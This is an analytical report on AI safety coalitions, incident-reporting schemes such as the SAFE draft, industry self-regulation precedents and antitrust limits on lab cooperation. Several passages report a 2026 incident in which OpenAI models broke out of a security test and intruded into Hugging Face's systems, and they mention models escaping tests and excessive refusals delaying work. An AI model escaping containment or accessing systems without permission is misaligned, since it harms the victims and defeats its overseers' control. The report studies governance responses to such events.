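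The Forum offers these reports as guidance and does not use them to grade its members' frameworks. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in other high-risk industries and grouped them by how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the whole process. They also noted that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. A vague sentence that the Forum's reports accept as normal practice could therefore gain legal weight.

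Twelve companies is twice the Forum's membership, so companies do adopt its main requirement without joining. Nvidia has also published a document of this kind, in which it said that it was not then developing frontier models but could apply its existing risk framework to its advanced ones. Nvidia might therefore meet more of the Forum's safety criterion than its absence from the Forum suggests, although a paper about adapting an existing process is a weaker commitment than a set of thresholds.

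### SAFE, the alliance's draft for agent incidents

The Open Secure AI Alliance published a proposal for sharing information about AI failures, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), eight days after its launch. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft it, and the Linux Foundation released it for comment on 4 August 2026. The alliance's website still listed it as a request for comments in the autumn, so it is not binding.

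Under the draft, a member would have to report any case in which an AI system got into someone else's system without permission or breached confidential information. It would also have to report a system that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the activity was unauthorised. Some near misses would count too. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a company could not excuse itself by saying its model believed it was in a simulation, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". The drafters obviously had in mind models that escape from security tests.

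The draft sets deadlines for each step:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where security and legal constraints allow |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

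The 72-hour limit comes from Cybersecurity Dive and the rest from Axios. Members would also have to keep the evidence, including the prompts, the agent's tool calls, and the permissions and credentials it held. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared an agent's harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can log everything the agent does.

SAFE's staff would then look for recurring failures and turn them into tests, detection rules or recommended settings that anyone could use. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) calls for independent governance, so that no vendor controls the findings, and the same process for open and proprietary systems. Government agencies could take part only as observers.

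SAFE follows a good model, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but leaves out an important part of it. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, normally does not punish someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. SAFE offers no such protection, Axios noted, and no private body could grant it. A company that reported an incident would be compiling prompts and logs that a victim's lawyers might later demand. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. That may be true of security teams, which have shared threat intelligence for years, but legal departments may well be less willing when their companies have to sign an agreement.

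The Frontier Model Forum had already argued in May that companies stop sharing information if they fear penalties or lawsuits, and that deadlines that assume a finished investigation produce unreliable reports. It also thought that near misses usually belong in voluntary channels, not formal reporting. SAFE addresses the concern about deadlines fairly well by asking for only an initial report within four days. The two bodies disagree less about near misses than they appear to, because the Forum was discussing mandatory reports to a government, while SAFE would be a private scheme. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but it found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. SAFE's definition is narrower and easier to apply, because it covers only a few kinds of event that a security team could recognise.

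### Guidance, tools and benchmarks

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) produces guidance that companies can use without joining. One working group deals with the software supply chain, where a company may install a model without knowing who trained it or whether anyone has tampered with it. The group extends existing rules for ordinary software, such as SLSA, which grades how well a producer can prove where a package came from. Another group helps security teams prepare for attacks on AI systems. In late 2025 the coalition published a framework for responding to AI incidents and guidance on signing models digitally, so buyers can check that nobody has altered the file.

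J.R. Rao of IBM, which promotes open models, and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic, which sells closed ones, co-chair the technical steering committee.

The AI Alliance's outputs are more varied. They include Project Tapestry, testing tools such as DoomArena, and a catalogue of training data with documented origins and licences.

None of this gives a buyer a simple verdict on a particular model. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium best known for speed tests of AI hardware, tried to provide one with AILuminate, a safety benchmark released in December 2024. The test gives a chatbot thousands of prompts covering 12 kinds of harm, from violent crime and weapons to privacy and unqualified professional advice. Other AI models judge the answers. The chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based mostly on how its rate of unsafe answers compares with a reference system's. MLCommons keeps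 some prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. The test works for both open and closed models.

AILuminate tests what a chatbot writes, so an agent that quietly breaks into a server would not lose marks for it. A model that refused every request would also score very well, although excessive refusals held up Hugging Face's staff in July.

The alliance's newest project, Model Risk Bench, addresses the problem of refusals. Nvidia released it on 1 December 2026 as a set of tests and training methods, developed with Microsoft and other alliance members, for finding and reducing risks in models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built the project's list of risks into a public index that compares open-weight and proprietary models. The index includes legitimate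 requests as well as harmful ones, which shows whether stronger safeguards have made a model less useful. Artificial Analysis is independent, but two of the alliance's founders wrote the list of risks it uses to rank their competitors. The list may not give enough weight to risks that are worse for open weights, such as a user removing the safeguards.

### What the Appia Foundation has issued

Appia has so far issued a white paper but no finished specification for assessing AI systems. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Appia on 17 June with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the chip designer Arm, Mastercard, and industrial companies such as Siemens, Ericsson and Mitsubishi Electric.

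The plan has two layers. One will set out requirements and guidance, drawing on international standards that are often too general to test against. The other will give assessors criteria and methods for checking whether a system meets the requirements. Companies would assess only the parts they are responsible for and pass the evidence to the companies that build on them. If OpenAI showed that a model met the relevant requirements, a bank building a product on it could reuse that evidence and test only what it had added.

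This could save much duplicated work. It would be harder to apply to open-weight models, because a customer who retrains one can change the behaviour described in the original evidence. The specifications would need a rule for how much retraining invalidates that evidence.

Members write the specifications in working groups open to all of them, and Nemko Digital urged companies to join early while the criteria are still being written. Nemko tests and certifies products, and another founder, Armilla AI, insures AI risks. Both would get more business from an agreed standard. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes independent checks against standards as a "critical missing trust layer". OpenAI and Google are also planning the Standards Authority, which would set qualifications for auditors. Appia could write the criteria and the authority could decide who is qualified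 to apply them, but neither has announced such a division.

### The Hugging Face breach, body by body

In the July 2026 breach, models from OpenAI, a Forum member, broke out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which had helped found the AI Alliance. The Accord did not exist then and SAFE is still a draft, so the table applies their terms as if they had been in force.

| Body | Before the breach | During it | Afterwards |
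|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Keep a framework and safety reviews that can delay a release | Nothing required; may warn the other members | Nothing required; may share what it learned |
| SAFE, as drafted | No rules on how to run a test | Warn the victim as soon as possible; keep the logs | Report in 4 business days; factual report in 30 days; update on repairs in 90 |
| White House Accord | Monitor models in training and ensure that they do not hack | Nothing on warning victims | Fix the fault; report to the auditor and board committee |
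| Coalition for Secure AI, AI Alliance, Agentic AI Foundation | Nothing required; some guidance available | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Appia Foundation | No specification yet | No specification yet | No specification yet |

Only the Accord has a promise that directly addresses the cause. A company that took it seriously would have checked that the test environment could contain a model with its refusals reduced, although the text lets the company decide how.

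The Forum's entry test covers safety reviews throughout a model's lifecycle, so a strict reading would include OpenAI's internal tests of an unreleased prototype. The Forum also published advice on the security of AI agents on 3 June, a few weeks earlier, but members don't have to follow it.

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, the Forum's agreement would have let it warn the other five members. A warning would have been worthwhile, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. The Forum keeps these exchanges confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one. Hugging Face would have received no warning through the Forum. The Forum's planned expansion would not obviously change that, because it starts with frontier developers and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. The agreement does much more to protect companies from attacks on their models than to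 protect everyone else from harm those models cause.

SAFE would have done the most to help the victim, Hugging Face. Its staff had to work out the intruder's path from their own logs, while OpenAI's systems presumably held the rest of the evidence, including the instructions the models had received and the commands they had sent. An early warning with some of that evidence might have saved the staff much of the work they needed a Chinese open-weight model to do.

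The deadlines matter less than the duty to warn. If the reporting period had started on Thursday 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI's confidential report would have been due on Wednesday 22 July, a day after it actually told the public. If OpenAI had known earlier, it would have had to report sooner, but only to SAFE.

All of this assumes that OpenAI would have joined the alliance, but neither it nor Anthropic is a member. The draft invites AI developers in general, so a lab might be able to take part without joining. Otherwise, SAFE would collect reports mainly from the companies that the labs' models attack.

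### How far membership explains the differences

Some of the differences follow from who the members are. The Forum's members train frontier models, and they ask for what a developer can do, such as testing a model for dangerous knowledge before release. Security and software firms helped write SAFE, so it covers the whole system around a model, including tools, permissions and monitoring. Its deadlines also look like the work of people who deal with hacked companies, which face legal reporting deadlines. US-listed companies must disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material, and European privacy law gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach to the regulator.

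Membership explains much less about what a body requires when the same companies ask for different things in different bodies. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to both the Forum and Appia, yet the Forum sets safety conditions for entry and Appia has set none. Four of the Forum's members signed the Accord, probably because a president asked them to, and it requires outside audits, which the Forum has never done.

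The host organisation seems to have a large influence on what a coalition asks of its members. The Linux Foundation runs the Agentic AI Foundation, Nvidia's alliance, Appia and Akrites, the project for repairing open-source software. Their members are quite different. Akrites, for example, includes two large banks and the telecoms company Vodafone as well as the leading labs, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). But all four produce shared code, specifications or repairs and leave members' own models alone, as open-source foundations usually do. A coalition that moves into such a foundation tends to adopt its practices. When GitLab announced that it was joining Nvidia's alliance, it listed code and documentation it had already made public, and no new obligation.

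Antitrust rules are another reason the Forum kept its agreement narrow, since they apply to its six competing labs whatever the labs think about safety. SAFE has yet to face that legal scrutiny. The alliance could publish a demanding draft in eight days because nobody had to sign it, whereas the Forum spent about a year agreeing its terms. If lawyers for more than a hundred organisations now go through SAFE line by line, they will probably try to soften the evidence rules and the 30-day public report first.

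## Whether membership changes conduct

None of the AI coalitions publishes figures that would show whether firms behave better after joining. Older industries provide stronger evidence. US chemical makers and nuclear operators each set out to regulate themselves after a disaster, and the nuclear operators appear to have been much more successful.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

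In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt.

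The codes listed more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Each company set its own goals, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the reports, and in the 1990s the association expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution of members and non-members using the emissions that facilities must report to the US government's Toxic Release Inventory. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit each year. They scored each facility against this estimate, with higher emissions counting as worse performance, and used the yearly change in score to measure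 whether it was improving relative to similar facilities.

Members improved no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly. In the simpler comparison, the members' lag was statistically significant for both whole firms and individual plants. The lag was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. That control makes an effect hard to detect because it relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. The safest reading is that the programme did not make its members improve faster.

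The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to firms that had not joined. The codes also covered more than pollution, and members may have done better on worker safety or emergency planning, which the study did not measure. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

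### Joining for cover

In 1990 a firm was more likely to belong to Responsible Care if it polluted more than others in its line of business. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had suffered from opportunism, including adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where the people most likely to claim are often the most eager to buy a policy. In a trade body, the company with the worst record gains most from sharing a badge with better companies, because outsiders can no longer easily tell them apart. A more innocent explanation is that weak performers have the most to learn.

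Joining can also worsen a company's conduct, because a member may put in less effort once membership has eased the pressure on it. Economists call this moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, also identified free riding as a problem, since one company's failure often harms the whole industry.

Adverse selection is a bigger risk for the AI Alliance and Nvidia's alliance, which set no conditions on members' own models, than for the Frontier Model Forum, whose entry test should keep out a firm with no safety record. But the Forum's criteria do not mention retesting members, which leaves it open to moral hazard.

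By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party checks, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to have impartial compliance checks and be backed by a threat from government or campaigning organisations.

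### What gave the nuclear industry's body its force

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill later examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

According to the commission, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other operators, spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year its president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it there, and a 5 triggered a shutdown.

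Nuclear plant operators had financial and regulatory reasons, as well as fear of embarrassment, to meet the standards of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, expected policyholders to belong to INPO and charged less for sites with top grades. INPO also reported serious problems to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. In the 1980s INPO's inspectors found employees asleep on the job at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. The NRC ordered a shutdown, a panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

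| | INPO, about 2010 | Responsible Care, 1990s | Frontier Model Forum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities | 130 to 160 companies | 6 companies |
| Who checks members | Inspectors, every two years | Each company checks itself | Probably the board, on entry |
| Who sees the results | Fellow chief executives; the regulator, if serious | The association | Unclear |
| Financial consequence | Insurance premiums | None stated | None stated |
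| Regulator behind it | NRC, which can close a plant | None that enforced the codes | None that licenses models |

The evidence that INPO worked is weaker in one respect than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. Every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody could compare members with non-members, and the NRC or better technology may explain some of the industry's improvement. The commission concluded only that INPO appeared to have helped. It also viewed Responsible Care more favourably than King and Lenox did, citing research that credited peer pressure among executives. The pollution figures are stronger evidence than that research, at least for the programme's first years.

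Like INPO, the Forum has few members, but it has little of what gave INPO its power. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, about 33 times the Forum's 2025 revenue, and it had about 400 employees, paid at industry rates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the Forum as perhaps the beginning of a similar body, but one with "a very long way to go". Nuclear operators also faced less competition than the labs do, because their prices and markets were regulated, so they lost little by helping a weak rival.

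Insurance is the part of the nuclear industry's model that AI firms could copy without a new regulator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory cover, ideally from an insurer the labs own jointly, so that each would pay if another caused a disaster. Several insurers already sell AI policies. Nuclear operators had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, but it did not prevent the accident.

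The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not be backed by a regulator at first. The commission warned against that arrangement, citing a voluntary 2004 programme in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

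### How 16 AI companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the closest AI equivalent of the chemicals study. Wang, Huang and colleagues graded the 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two of them each scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

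Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, though the paper gives two averages for this, 17% and 23%. They differ because the introduction lists Palantir among the companies scoring zero, but the final table gives it 100%. Either way, most of the companies published nothing that counted. Some may have had good security without disclosing it, since describing defences in detail can help an attacker.

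The table shows the firms that matter most to the coalitions. Red-teaming means attacking one's own models to find dangerous behaviour.

| Company | Main role | Overall | Red-teaming | Weight security | Information sharing | Rewards for reporting flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model developer | 83% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | Model developer | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
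| Google | Model developer and cloud provider | 77% | 67% | 33% | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | Cloud provider | 73% | 33% | 67% | 75% | 100% |
| Amazon | Cloud provider | 67% | 33% | 33% | 75% | 50% |
| Meta | Model developer | 67% | 67% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Nvidia | Chip maker | 50% | 67% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The two independent labs did best, and the two firms that are mainly cloud providers, Amazon and Microsoft, did worst on red-teaming. Nvidia scored higher than both on red-teaming but scored badly on sharing information. It did as well as Google and Amazon on public reporting, which is not in the table. Nvidia was the only large chip maker in the sample, so its results may not represent other chip makers.

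Part of the difference comes from giving every company the same commitments. Meta published the weights of its main models, so it had less to protect than OpenAI, although it still had to protect its unreleased models. Wang and colleagues recommended tailoring commitments to each role in the supply chain. For a cloud provider, that might mean promises about the customers it serves.

### Forum members and everyone else

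The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This is the best available comparison of members and non-members, and at first sight it suggests that the Forum works.

The difference has several other possible causes. The scoring slightly favours members, because companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum. Removing that point would shrink the gap only from 34 percentage points to 32. Selection is a larger problem, because the Forum admits only companies that already do much of what earns points in the study. Most members are also rich companies with large policy teams, which helps in a study that gives points for publishing documents.

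All six members were among the first seven companies to make the commitments, in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37%. Its score could reflect its absence from the Forum, or only that it was a small start-up. Scoring Amazon and Meta before and after they joined in May 2024 would have been a better test, but Wang and colleagues scored companies only once, at the end of that year.

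Published safety frameworks have the same problem. All six Forum members have one, but SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies, so at least six non-members have one too. Nobody seems to have counted how many other companies ought to have one, so a percentage for non-members would mean little. An entry test that requires published guidelines would also produce a high rate among members even if joining changed nothing.

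A pledge made at the 2024 Seoul summit explains the timing of Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks better than Forum membership does. Microsoft helped found the Forum in July 2023 but did not publish its framework until February 2025, the same month as Amazon. Both companies had promised in Seoul to have one ready for the next summit, which took place in Paris that February. Discussions at the Forum may still have improved the texts.

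A published framework also does not bind the company that wrote it. Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, and some observers thought the changes weakened several commitments. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), no outside body could object or demand a justification. The same paper reports, however, that several labs have delayed or restricted releases because of their own tests, so self-imposed rules sometimes change conduct.

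Accidents may change a company's conduct more than membership does. OpenAI had belonged to the Forum for three years when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Afterwards it paused some training and stopped work on its next major model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hugging Face's disclosure and the public alarm probably influenced those decisions more than anything the Forum's members told OpenAI in private.

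### Rules that only the leaders can afford

Critics of the coalitions worry that membership will change how other companies behave but not how the members do. They accuse the leading firms of regulatory capture, or bending rules to suit the companies the rules are supposed to restrain. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter AI Central in July 2026, pointed out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it.

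AI Central later applied the argument to the White House Accord. If the Accord's measures became law, as its text allows, the six signatories would already have the required teams, auditors and committees, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to build them from scratch. The newsletter also argued that signing required no changes because every signatory already had these controls. That may be an exaggeration, since the signatories later had to set deadlines for introducing some of them.

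Some coalitions also give members a commercial advantage. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets a consortium use its Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure, and members got access to a version of the model that others could not buy. This could break antitrust law, according to an analysis on the competition-policy site ProMarket that AI Central cited. The project has an obvious safety purpose, because a model that finds flaws can also help attackers, but members still benefit commercially.

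The leading firms first reply that few others know enough to write the rules. The Deepwater Horizon commission accepted this argument for drilling. It thought government would never match the industry's expertise, partly because government could not match the industry's salaries. The same is probably true of frontier AI, where much of the knowledge comes from training models that no outsider has seen.

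Supporters of coalitions also argue that shared rules remove the reward for cutting corners. A lab that spends three more months on testing loses customers to one that does not, and an accident at the careless lab would hurt the careful one too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore predicts that labs acting alone will take much less care than they should. If every lab had to run the same tests, none would lose customers by running them. This works only if the rules cover every lab that could take those customers, so a standards body of three companies would solve only part of the problem.

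The oil industry's experience is a warning to both sides. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards that the US government adopted as regulations, and it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the Institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The rules kept nobody out, but they were too weak to prevent a disaster. This makes the Forum's decision not to lobby look wiser.

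The strength of the regulatory capture charge depends on whom a rule covers. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can easily pay for an audit, but the same requirement could ruin a ten-person firm that adapts an open model. A rule limited to frontier models would harm competition much less, provided the leading companies do not also decide which models count as frontier.

### What US law lets rivals agree on

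Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies may generally work together on safety, but an agreement among competitors to produce less, or later, looks like cartel conduct. In a 2014 joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considered technical information, such as an attack's signature or a way to block it, unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished it from information about prices, output, customers and business plans, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026.

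The table applies these principles to what AI coalitions do or might want to do. How a court would rule depends on the details.

| Agreement between rival labs | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share jailbreaks, attack signatures and defences | Low | Close to what the 2014 statement covers |
| Adopt a common safety test | Fairly low | Each lab still decides what to release, but a test designed to exclude a rival would be risky |
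| Do safety research together | Fairly low | The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial protection |
| Refuse to supply a lab that breaks the rules | High | Could be an illegal boycott |
| Slow down training or cap capabilities | High | Could count as restricting output or innovation |
| Agree on release dates | High | The 2014 statement does not cover it |

The Forum's information-sharing agreement falls in the first row, and its narrow list of permitted uses looks like an effort to stay there.

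In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the labs to slow development until safety research caught up. Holland & Knight warned that such an agreement could count as a conspiracy to restrict output, even if its purpose was safety. Any lab may still slow down by itself, because a decision made alone is not an agreement, but it then risks losing customers to faster rivals.

### What the agencies did in autumn 2026

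Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, on 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said this was his personal opinion.

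On the same day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company saw no need for a waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that he cited airlines as an industry whose companies help one another on safety. Lehane and Amodei may have disagreed less than it seemed, because Lehane was talking about joint safety work, while Amodei also wanted a coordinated slowdown.

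The Justice Department was a little more welcoming. In April the acting head of its antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, had said that it was monitoring how AI companies share information, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Stanley Woodward, who was in charge of the division by autumn, suggested that existing law was flexible enough for safety work and promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Mondaq noted that a company can also use the department's business-review process to ask in advance whether the department would challenge a plan.

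Neither agency had granted an exemption when these statements appeared. The companies also lacked general guidance, because the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central. In October the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance. AI Central reported that the FTC disclosed a separate investigation of AI companies on 30 September. That investigation concerns how the companies contained their agents and what they told the public, not whether they colluded.

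Some companies continued to seek an antitrust exemption. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI firms had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Others thought an exemption was unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work, and Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to coordinate than the dispute suggests.

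Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempted data theft by Chinese companies. Most of that sharing probably needs little protection, so the bill would mainly reassure cautious lawyers. That could still matter, given how long the Forum's own agreement took. But the bill would not cover an agreement to slow down. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether such an agreement was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

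Antitrust law also limits how a coalition can punish its members. King and Lenox cited this as one reason the chemical association had so little control over companies that ignored the codes. Six competing labs that fined or expelled a seventh would face the same limits. INPO could be much tougher because the power to close a plant belonged to the NRC.
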